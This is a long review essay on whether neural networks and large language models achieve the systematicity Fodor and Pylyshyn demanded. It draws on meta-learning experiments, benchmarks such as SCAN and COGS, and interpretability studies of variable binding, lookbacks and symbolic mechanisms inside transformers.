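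Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. It is hard to imagine someone being able to learn words for "three times" and "five times" but not one for "four times". But people got almost a fifth of the original queries wrong. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave each word one circle, as if every word named a colour. Each participant saw only one assignment of words and colours, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people also do worse with yellow.

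The two sides would also disagree about what comparing the network with people could settle. Lake and Baroni think people are not purely algebraic, and they wanted a network as systematic as people are. If people had the same trouble with the new strings, the network would be a better model of them, and the claim that human thought is systematic would need qualifying. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that the 1988 challenge concerned the system that generates behaviour, so even a perfect imitation of human answers would not answer it.

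### Behaviour and representation

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace much of the confusion to two uses of "systematicity". Behavioural systematicity is correct performance across all structurally related cases, regardless of what produces it. Representational systematicity is the reuse of the same internal constituents across those cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds must have representational systematicity, but most benchmarks measure only behavioural systematicity.

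One can exist without the other even in a language with no gaps. In the example of the list of four sentences, teaching speakers a new name would distinguish those who have a list from those who have a grammar. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed this kind of test in 1985, as Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Frege to ChatGPT*.

Lake and Baroni's task is much like Evans's test, with "gazzer" as the new name. But their network had practised the test itself 100,000 times, and Evans was not thinking of speakers who had done that. After that much practice, a network may pass because it has learned what answers this kind of test requires, and it may then fail, as this one did, when the test changes slightly.

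### How new is a new combination?

Vegner and colleagues use three grades of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 to judge whether a benchmark requires systematic behaviour at all. The grades differ in how far the test cases depart from the training data.

- A learner with *weak* systematicity can handle new combinations of familiar words, provided each word has already occurred in the same position. Having learned from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John".
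- With *quasi-systematicity*, it can do the same inside embedded clauses, provided simple sentences in the training data have shown each word in the position it has in the clause.
- With *strong* systematicity, it can handle words in positions they never occupied in training, in simple sentences and embedded clauses alike.

Hadley thought strong systematicity was closest to what people have. A child who hears "the wug ran" can understand "she fed the wug" without having heard "wug" as the object of a verb.

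Many tests of systematicity seem to require only a weak form of it. SCAN's simplest test withholds up to 99% of the commands from training, but even with 98% withheld, each command without "and" or "after" still appears about eight times on average as part of the remaining commands. Vegner and colleagues therefore suspect that this test requires only weak systematicity. They classify the "systematicity" test in another benchmark, PCFG SET, and many tests of vision the same way. SCAN's "jump" test aims at strong systematicity without embedding, but other researchers got good results on SCAN with simple modelling tricks that needed neither structured representations nor systematicity.

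COGS does require strong systematicity, but its scores are hard to interpret because they also depend on how its logical formulas are written. A revised version, ReCOGS, removes irrelevant symbols from the formulas and numbers the variables differently, without changing the meanings. The same models did much better on new sentence structures in ReCOGS, so part of their apparent inability to generalise was trouble with the notation.

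The grade of systematicity that Lake and Baroni's task requires depends on whether we count only the fourteen examples or everything the network has trained on. "Gazzer" never appears next to another word in the examples, so by that measure the task requires strong systematicity. But it requires much less if we count all the training, because the network's whole vocabulary is eight words and six colours, and across 100,000 languages it had ample practice with these words in the positions where the test puts them. Lake and Baroni similarly say that the method works when the examples make a new language resemble the ones used in training, even if the query doesn't resemble the examples.

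### Language models trained on almost everything

This problem is worse for large language models, because outsiders don't know what their training data contain. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves. Invented words help only in part. They ensure that "gazzer" is not in the training data, but the data may still include puzzles in which one word means "repeat three times".

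In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 the fourteen examples. It got 58% of the queries right when the examples and queries were sorted by length, and 14% when they were in random order. These figures are too old to show what current models can do. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because Lake and Baroni put the task and the human and machine answers online, where later models may have trained on them.

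*COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks built by combining transformations, ran into the same difficulty. It gave frontier language models five worked examples and asked for a combination the examples didn't include. It presents the results only as a baseline, because a controlled test would require knowing what the models had trained on.

Controlled studies of smaller systems suggest that the range of training data matters, but their results differ on whether it is enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes one line of work in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations, as long as training covered enough of the possibilities, and another in which coverage alone was not always sufficient. Most of this research used supervised or tightly controlled training, so it doesn't directly show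 how the later stages of training affect a modern language model.

Irie and Lake (2024) are more optimistic. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, they argue that networks become systematic when training rewards systematic behaviour and lets them practise it, and that predicting varied text with feedback partly provides both. They think this helps explain some of language models' successes. A separate experiment, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, supports their basic claim. A network that had practised on related tasks applied rules from its examples to combinations of colours and animals that the examples left out.

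Current models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Woydt and colleagues think Lake and Baroni's network failed partly because it had to answer in one go, without checking a rule against the examples. They see recent language models trained to reason as progress. But if a model succeeds by writing "wif means three times" and then reading it back, some of the constituents are in the text, which everyone agrees can store symbols. Its success would then be weaker evidence about how the network represents structure internally.

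### If a network passed every test

A network that passed a demanding test without such help might reuse the same constituents in every case, or it might use some other method that happens to work. Psychologists who study animals have faced the same problem. In one task, an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success as evidence that the animal grasped the relation "same", until others showed that some animals were responding only to how varied the items were.

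If a network could pass a test only by behaving systematically, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from its success that it had systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues argue that a network that passed without such representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Hadley and Michael Hayward made nearly this claim about their own network in the 1990s. In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), Hadley argues that the network provides a basis for explaining systematicity in understanding a limited range of sentences, and that it doesn't use structure-sensitive processing. Aizawa rejected both claims.

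A network that behaved systematically without classical constituents would refute the claim that systematic behaviour requires them, but it would not explain why people are systematic. For this reason, Woydt and colleagues think a single successful network does not threaten Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would.

This is the best case for treating meta-learning as an answer to the argument, because it offers a reason for systematic behaviour to arise in one network after another. The evidence is still incomplete. Lake and Baroni say that not every run trained successfully, and the network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested had gaps even though it was chosen for its high performance. The explanation would also have to apply to people. Lake and Baroni don't claim that children practise on thousands of artificial grammars, but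 they suggest that children may get better at combining words through experience. Irie and Lake leave open whether natural surroundings provide the right incentives and practice.

### When a network fails

Failure seems easier to interpret. A system that applies one rule to every colour should not do four times better with green than with yellow, so the retests are evidence against a fully systematic mechanism in Lake and Baroni's network. They are much weaker evidence about neural networks in general. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with generic architectures don't behave systematically, but they tested only one small transformer and variants of it.

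Even that network's behavior may not show what it represents. Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows of a language, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man named Bill might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and still know how such sentences work. Similarly, a network might represent structure systematically but make an error at a later stage. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose activations contained the variables it needed for new combinations, but which didn't use them and got the answers wrong.

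Anyone who attributes a failure to performance has to name what interfered, or the same explanation could excuse any failure. If limited memory were the cause, errors should increase with length, and repeating a colour once should be the easiest rule. The trouble with yellow may arise because the network works out the right arrangement but represents this colour badly. An interchange intervention could test this. Researchers would run a query that the network gets wrong with yellow as the held-out colour, and replace the internal state for yellow with the state for green from a run that it gets right. If the network then put green circles in all the right places, it would have worked out the arrangement correctly, and the fault would lie in how it represents yellow.

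## Do language models contain variables and reusable constituents?

A network can produce correct answers from a rule or from a list. To find out which it uses, researchers have to look inside it, and they need a standard for telling the two apart. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed one in 1990, when he asked what it would take for a system to know a rule that nobody had written into it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's standard to language models.

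### One cause for a whole pattern

Davies called this kind of knowledge tacit and placed it between merely conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. A system conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever produces them. It knows the rule explicitly if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it. It knows the rule tacitly if all the answers that share a pattern have the same internal cause.

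Suppose two small networks each receive three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate. Both complete the first three with "Paris" and the others with "Berlin". In one network, all the Eiffel Tower prompts activate the same internal unit, which produces "Paris". The other network has memorised the six prompts and has a separate path for each. Their answers are identical, but an intervention would distinguish them. If an experimenter changes the shared unit so that it produces "Rome", all three answers about the Eiffel Tower change and the answers about the Brandenburg Gate don't, whereas changing one path in the second network changes only one answer.

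Davies called the shared unit a "causal common factor". He also required that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs with similar meanings share a property that leads them to the common factor. He thought networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern marks every input about coffee. Budding replies that the patterns only have to be close in activation space, because a network can process nearby patterns in the same way.

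The main evidence in the paper comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited an early language model in 2022 so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original prompt, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to paraphrases or changed unrelated answers. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

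The result of Davies's test also depends on which pattern is tested, and the pattern here is narrow. A model could have one common factor for the Eiffel Tower, another for the Brandenburg Gate and so on, and still store landmarks as a long list of separate entries. Fodor and Pylyshyn were interested in a much wider pattern that covers every sentence of the form "x loves y". To pass the test for that pattern, a network needs something like a variable, meaning a state that does the same job whichever name fills it. It should also reuse its constituents, so that "Ann" makes the same contribution whether Ann loves someone or someone loves her.

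Text that pairs things for the first time is a good place to look for variables and reusable constituents. If a prompt contains the new fact that Ann loves pie, the model can't have stored this in its weights during training, so it must bind "Ann" to "pie" in its activations.

### A label for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models prompts in which Alice lives in France's capital and Bob lives in Thailand's, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, or binding ID, and adds it to the representations of both members:

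state at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name label 0
state at "France" = vector for France + country label 0
state at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name label 1
state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country label 1

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label has the same number as Bob's.

Addition works here because each word keeps its own vector in the residual stream. If the model added all four states together, it would lose the pairings, just as a plain sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

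To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between label 0 and label 1 by averaging over many prompts. They then used this difference to swap the labels on the two countries in LLaMA-30b, without changing the countries. If the proposal is right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the accuracy measured against the original pairs.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
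|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the best evidence. Exchanging both sets of labels restores the original pairs and, as expected, it restored the answers. Almost any damage could lower accuracy, but two kinds of damage would not normally cancel out. Adding random vectors instead hardly affected accuracy.

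These labels do well on Davies's test because a single difference vector works for many names and countries, which would be surprising if the model had a separate code for each pair. Feng and Steinhardt also found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, and could transfer the IDs from one task to another. However, they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

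However, the names always referred to residents, and the countries were always where they lived. The experiment shows that the model can represent "Alice" in either the first or the second pair. It does not show that the model would represent her the same way when she loves someone as when someone loves her, which is harder to establish.

### Pointers and addresses

A label is only useful if the model can look something up with it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced such lookups in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In the basic version, neither character sees what the other does. The model must say what a character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know.

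The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of identifying information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token next to information the model may need later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head there matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward, similar to how a computer uses a memory address to fetch a stored value.

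Suppose the original story says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the state at the final token from the second run into the first. What happened depended on the layer:

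- After layer 56, the model answered "tea".
- Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer".

"Beer" is the right answer if the copied state means "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the original. It is the wrong answer to the original question, and the second story doesn't mention beer at all. By layer 56 the model has used this pointer to look up the drink, so copying the state there transfers the drink itself.

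An earlier lookup produces the pointer. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, and by layers 33 to 38 the state at each drink also contains the markers of its character and container. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find the right drink's marker, then uses that marker to find the drink.

In stories that say one character can see the other, Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback. Changing only the sentence about who can see whom affected the answer up to layer 23, and changing only the question and answer tokens affected it after layer 31. Between those layers, neither change affected the answer alone, but both together did. This is consistent with the first change altering the address, the second altering the pointer, and the two having to match. It is less clear what the model retrieves, because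 with only two characters, several kinds of information would have the same effect.

The basic lookup closely resembles a symbolic algorithm, and the "beer" result is strong evidence that it affects the answer. The markers' function also doesn't depend on the particular drinks. But each experiment used 80 stories, all of which the model already answered correctly. Each story had just two characters and two objects, so "first" and "second" were enough to identify everything.

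### What happens with twenty pairs

Longer lists make the difference between a position and a variable easier to see. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists with up to twenty groups of items in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Their short example uses two prompts:

- The original pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
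- The other pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

Researchers copied the state at the final token from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The result shows what kind of pointer the state contains.

| Mechanism | What the copied state identifies | Answer it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
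| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the item "pie" itself | pie |

If the copied state had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The lexical mechanism is the one a programmer would probably write, since it looks up Ann and returns whatever she loves. The reflexive mechanism is less intuitive, but the model needs it because attention in these models only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" attached. It has to find "tea" first, obtain a pointer to "Tim", and follow it back.

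A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would have the same effect in this test, so the researchers also used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original. The model answered "cod" when they copied the state one layer later than usual, but not when they copied it at the usual layer, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

With twenty groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model tracked position only approximately. The other two mechanisms helped identify the exact item.

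Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for how strongly the model favours the item in group i:

score(i) = a bell curve centred on the position the model looks for + a bonus if i is the lexical match + a bonus if i is the reflexive match

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's similarity to the model's output probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from treating all twenty items as equally likely. These comparisons used the model's probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so 0.95 measures how well the formula predicts average behaviour rather than individual answers.

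A symbolic lookup table would return Pete's pie as reliably from tenth place in a list as from first, and would not tend to return his neighbour's jam instead. The network's errors look more like those of a system that represents nearby positions with similar vectors. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that binding IDs form a continuous space, and that models distinguish two IDs more easily when they are further apart in it. People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so a network that departs from the symbolic algorithm may still be doing the task the way people do.

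The mixture also changed when the researchers added filler text between the groups. The lexical mechanism weakened as they added more. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Davies asked for one common factor, but these models have three overlapping mechanisms. Each works for many different names and foods, so the models are causally systematic across items. They are less systematic across positions, because the answer to the same question can depend on a different mixture of mechanisms when a pair moves from the edge of a list to the middle.

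### A network learns to follow variables

In the stories and lists, researchers started with finished models. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch and followed it as it learned. Its task was to read a short program and report the value of a variable. A simple version is

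k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:

The last line is a question about the value of w. To answer it, the network has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The real programs had sixteen assignments and a question, with chains of one to four steps and other assignments that were irrelevant to the answer.

Training had three phases. At first the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. It then learned to guess the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56%. These guesses worked well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. In the last phase, its accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

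The researchers then changed the number at the start of a chain, such as the 2 above, and copied internal states from the changed run into the original one to see where the number went. In many programs, it moved from the right-hand side of one relevant assignment to the right-hand side of the next in successively later layers. One attention head contributed to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses the same operation instead of learning a separate one for each.

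They also looked for the parts of the internal state that carry the numbers and the variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers between two programs had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87.08% of the time. So the network largely keeps a variable's name separate from its value, as ordinary programs do. It also has to recognise j both when j receives a value and when another variable refers to it. This is closer to reuse across roles than keeping Alice among the residents is.

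But the network kept using its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had two or more steps, the number reached the end of the program by an early layer without passing through the chain. The network used the general mechanism when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer, whereas an interpreter for a programming language would follow the chain every time.

The account is also incomplete, because in programs with four-step chains the researchers could trace the number only through the second step, although the network almost always got the answer right. And the 99.9% accuracy doesn't show that the network could follow a longer chain, because the test programs had the same length and range of steps as the training programs. If each step takes place in later layers than the one before, a twelve-layer network can follow only a limited number of steps, whereas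 a symbolic program could repeat the step as often as needed.

Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. That description fits the cases in which the number follows the chain, but the whole network combines this memory with a heuristic based on where answers usually are.

### Abstract patterns

Variables in a program have names, but psychologists have also studied patterns with unnamed variables that a learner has to infer. "Lamp river lamp" has the pattern ABA because the third word repeats the first, while "lamp river river" has the pattern ABB because the third word repeats the second. Anyone who has learned either pattern can apply it to words that have never occurred together.

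Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made of random words and the first two words of a third. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. The researchers propose that it does so in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the words before it and record whether it plays the part of A or B.
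2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the examples to predict whether A or B comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that plays this part in the unfinished example and copy it.

To separate the parts from the words, they used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

- lamp river lamp, apple door → apple
- river lamp lamp, door apple → apple

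In both prompts, the word before the comma is "lamp" and the right answer is "apple", but "lamp" plays the part of A in the first prompt and B in the second. If the researchers copy only the information "B comes last" from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer "door", the second word of the unfinished example. As with "beer", neither prompt would normally produce this answer. The intervention pushed the model towards "door", and only a small share of the attention heads had much effect. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least effective heads from the same layers did so only when almost all the heads were gone.

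This is good evidence of a common cause that works for arbitrary words, but that cause has a simpler description. The study used only two patterns, so "the last word is A" is always true in ABA and never in ABB. A state that meant "repeat the first word" or "repeat the second word" would have the same effects as a variable. This reading fits the study's finding that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", which other researchers had identified as representations of the task a model is doing. An instruction to repeat the first word is abstract and passes Davies's test for the pattern ABA, but a variable should do more, such as take part in many different patterns alongside other variables.

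Yang and colleagues also found that the supposed variables were not entirely abstract. The outputs of the heads in the first two stages depended mostly on a word's role, but they also carried some information about which word it was. The researchers suggest this could explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects how well a language model reasons about its form, as it does in people.

### The effect of varied training data

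Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the same kind of task to find out when these mechanisms develop. Their main measure was the flip rate. They calculated the average difference between the network's state at the last word of an ABA example and at the last word of an ABB example, and used it to turn one into the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gives the answer that the other pattern requires. For transformers the size of GPT-2 small, it depended heavily on the training data:

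| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% |
| 100,000 different prompts | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words, two patterns | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more words, two patterns | close to 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |

The network with 100 words and two patterns shows the contrast between Davies's two systems in practice. It answered new prompts correctly, but shifting its state in this way hardly ever changed the pattern it followed. Its flip rate rose sharply when the researchers trained it for much longer. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network lacks a common factor, because the network might store it in a form that one fixed vector can't change. But a behavioural test suggested that small vocabularies encourage shortcuts. When each word had played only one part during training,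 networks with 100 words failed if the words exchanged parts, while networks with larger vocabularies succeeded.

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. Two of the altered transformers still had flip rates of 100%, and a third reached about 90%. A plain MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train. They found that varied data had a similar effect in a task that required binding items into pairs.

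They conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. The MLP result also shows that measuring a flip rate reveals little about the mechanism, since nobody yet knows how the MLP does the task. Even their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama3-70B. The transformers replaced the other two stages by rotating the representations of the two words in the unfinished example so that later layers would read out the right one. Two networks can therefore both have a state for the pattern but use it differently.

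### Arithmetic by many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", so they seem to have no general procedure for arithmetic. It classifies individual neurons by the partial rules they implement. For example, it gives one neuron two labels, one for results in a narrow range around 5 and one for results with a particular pattern of digits. This neuron most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05", but it also promotes 948 and 891, which don't seem to fit either label.

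An invented example shows how such neurons could add. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favour every answer from 80 to 89, and another might favour every answer that ends in 5. The only answer that both favour is 85. Each neuron is a common cause of the answers it favours, but neither is a common cause of correct addition in general, and there may be nothing in the model that is. By contrast, the method that children learn at school adds the last digits and carries in the same way for every pair of numbers.

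A network can combine partial clues and still be systematic. McCracken and colleagues argue that in networks trained on modular addition, neurons also favour groups of answers, and the right answer belongs to all the groups. But those groups come from regular waves that treat every number alike, so one short formula describes them all. If a language model has learned its partial rules one at a time, there may be no such formula, and some sums may be covered by too few rules. Removing a neuron should then harm only the sums it helps with.

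A model could use general lookups for one part of a problem and partial rules for another. If a user tells a model that Ann has 47 stamps and Tim has 38, and asks how many they have together, the model might find both numbers with pointers that would work for any names, then add them with rules that work better for some numbers than for others.

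## Does the "mere implementation" charge apply to learned networks?

A sceptic could deny that a circuit explains either part of the model's work on the stamps. If the model finds the numbers for Ann and Tim with a general lookup, it implements a symbolic algorithm. The algorithm then explains the answer, and the circuit only shows how one model carries it out. If the model adds with a collection of partial rules, it implements no algorithm, and the circuit is detail without a generalisation. This argument applies the 1988 dilemma to people who study trained networks instead of people who use networks to model the mind.

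The second half of the charge relies on too strict a standard for what counts as a generalisation. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 855 have an answer between 80 and 89. If one neuron makes all of those answers more likely, removing it should make the model worse at those 855 sums and have little effect on the other 9,145. That is a generalisation, though a much narrower one than "it adds".

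The first half is more serious, because it accepts that researchers have found something real and denies that it explains anything.

### Can anyone undo what a network has combined?

Some critics don't accept even that much. Walid Saba, an AI researcher, uses Fodor and Pylyshyn in a post for Communications of the ACM to argue that nobody can give a network's hidden layers a semantics. He is replying to Browne and Swift, who argued in 2020 that there can be no explanation without semantics and hoped that researchers would find the semantics inside the network. An explanation of the kind they wanted might say that a network labelled a picture "building" because neuron 41435, which responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". Saba thinks they should give up, for these reasons:

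1. There is no explanation without semantics.
2. There is no semantics unless one can undo composition, meaning that one can get from a whole back to its parts.
3. Nobody can undo composition in a deep network.

In a symbolic system, the structure of "John loves Mary" shows which parts went into it. In a network, a neuron multiplies its inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. If the sum is 0.87, infinitely many combinations of these four numbers could have produced it, so Saba concludes that the parts cannot be recovered from the sum.

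But training has already fixed the weights, so only the two inputs are unknown. If both weights are 1, then x₁ + x₂ = 0.87, which still has infinitely many solutions, so Saba is right that this neuron alone doesn't determine its inputs. Adding a second neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ and has an activation of 0.13 leaves only one solution, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.37. Layers have many neurons, and although some layers lose information, Sutter and colleagues' proof about transformers with random weights shows that they needn't. Unbinding a tensor product can also recover its parts.

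Nobody has to work backwards from 0.87, because the forward-pass trace also records the inputs. A classical computer's output doesn't reveal its inputs either. If a calculator shows 5, someone might have entered 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. We can break the expression "2 + 3" into parts but not its value, so we explain the calculator's answer by looking at the steps it took to reach it.

Researchers have also recovered combinations from language models in practice. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a method that Feng and others published in 2024. One classifier finds the names in a model's activations, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country. Together they produce a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method covers only small invented worlds with a fixed set of relations, but it does what Saba's third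 premise rules out.

Saba also draws a stronger conclusion from the 1988 paper than it supports. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that connectionist models have states that represent things. As Chalmers noted in 1993, they held that networks lack a compositional semantics "unless they implement a classical architecture", an exception Saba leaves out. Saba also accepts that a group of hidden units can represent a cat's whiskers, yet he concludes that no collection of neurons has a meaningful semantics.

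A vector by itself can be decomposed in many ways, so researchers who propose one decomposition have to show, usually by intervening, that the rest of the network uses it.

### Pawns and coconuts

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, answer the charge that circuits are real but irrelevant. They think the charge depends on a bad inference from multiple realisation. If different physical systems can have the same belief, then having that belief can't be the same thing as being in one particular physical state. This gives psychology its own subject matter, which McGrath and Russin call ontological autonomy. Methodological autonomy is the further claim that psychologists can and must study the mind without looking at what realises it. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, but not methodological autonomy.

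Their example is chess. People can play with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn doesn't depend on size, shape or material. A player who wants to know how to use pawns to control the centre can ignore these things because the player already knows the rules. Someone working out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that the pieces in the front row look the same, since this suggests that they move the same way. This clue is useful in a game with wooden pieces, even though a game with coconuts would lack it. McGrath and Russin think people who study minds are in the position of this observer.

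The same bad inference can lead to the opposite conclusion. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that if mental states were multiply realised, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. They gave good evidence that it is relevant and concluded that mental states are not multiply realised. McGrath and Russin accept the evidence but reject the inference from multiple realisation to irrelevance, which Fodor and Pylyshyn also rely on.

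McGrath and Russin also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, someone has specified every step of a computation in advance, and each step corresponds to a change in the physical system. A system that departs from the specification isn't an implementation of it, just as people who move their pawns sideways aren't playing chess. In the loose sense, a network implements something like compositionality if what it does fits a rather vague idea of it. Fodor and Pylyshyn, they argue, use the loose sense to classify networks as implementations, then switch to the strict sense to conclude that nobody can learn anything new from them. But a network that implements syntax only in the loose sense may do so in a way that leads linguists to revise their theory of syntax.

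A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that any network which behaves systematically must implement a classical architecture. Russin and colleagues point out that the evidence supports only the claim that it could. One way to justify "must" is to define a classical architecture as whatever produces systematic behaviour. But then saying that a network has one only redescribes its behaviour, and the classical theory no longer explains that behaviour. Russin and colleagues recommend using interpretability to find out what the networks do. They expect the networks to fall somewhere between copying a symbolic theory perfectly and not resembling one at all.

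McGrath and Russin think the charge properly applies to the claim, made by some connectionists in the 1980s, that networks made symbolic theories obsolete. If a language model writes grammatical sentences because it has learned syntactic structure, its success confirms what linguists have said about syntax.

The chess example gives a reason to study circuits, but it doesn't show that circuits explain anything. Once the observer has worked out the rules, the rules explain why a pawn may not move sideways, and the pawn's shape was only evidence of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and say that circuits, too, are only evidence of the algorithm, and that the algorithm is the explanation. A reply to them has to identify something that remains unexplained once we know the algorithm.

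### One machine, and an algorithm nobody wrote

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain a law about minds. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explaining neural networks at the level of the model, so its task may be to explain how a single network behaves.

Which details are irrelevant depends on what is being explained. The properties of the machine may not matter to a theory of the mind, but an engineer who wants to know why one model gave a user the wrong drug dosage has no reason to ignore anything about the model. If the error occurred because the model confused two entries near the middle of a long list, that confusion explains the error, even if no other model would have made the same mistake.

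Fodor and Pylyshyn could agree and say that this is engineering, not psychology. They would be right, so the point doesn't help people who use networks as models of human thought. It also doesn't help much with claims about language models in general.

A second difference from 1988 is that the algorithm isn't known beforehand. A programmer writes an algorithm before a machine runs it, so anyone can read the program to learn how the machine gets its results. With a trained network, researchers have to look for the algorithm after training. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network added modulo 113, but they didn't know that it used waves to do so until they looked inside. A sceptic who says that the wave algorithm explains the network's answers, and the circuit doesn't, is relying on an algorithm that researchers found by studying the circuit.

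Even if a sceptic insists that the circuit was only a means of discovery, "this network runs the clock algorithm" is still a claim about the inside of the network, which is why later work could cast doubt on it. There are several ways to add, and the circuit is the evidence that the network uses this one.

In some sciences, people don't even have the higher-level theory. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that AI systems have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often can't understand the patterns they rely on. He thinks interpretability can help, though he isn't a neutral judge, since his company invests heavily in this research. But if a network has found a regularity in proteins that no biologist has described, researchers can't explain its predictions by citing a known algorithm instead of the circuit.

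### The same architecture, with and without the structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what follows from a system's architecture. Systematicity still doesn't follow from the architecture of transformers. Russin and colleagues describe transformers as extremely unbiased learners, without explicit rules or built-in sensitivity to constituents.

But architecture only partly determines how a trained network works. Li and Webb's transformers had the same architecture, yet whether they developed a reusable state for a pattern depended heavily on the training data. The 1988 argument is right that networks *as such* don't explain systematicity, but the candidate explanation is now a combination of architecture, data and training.

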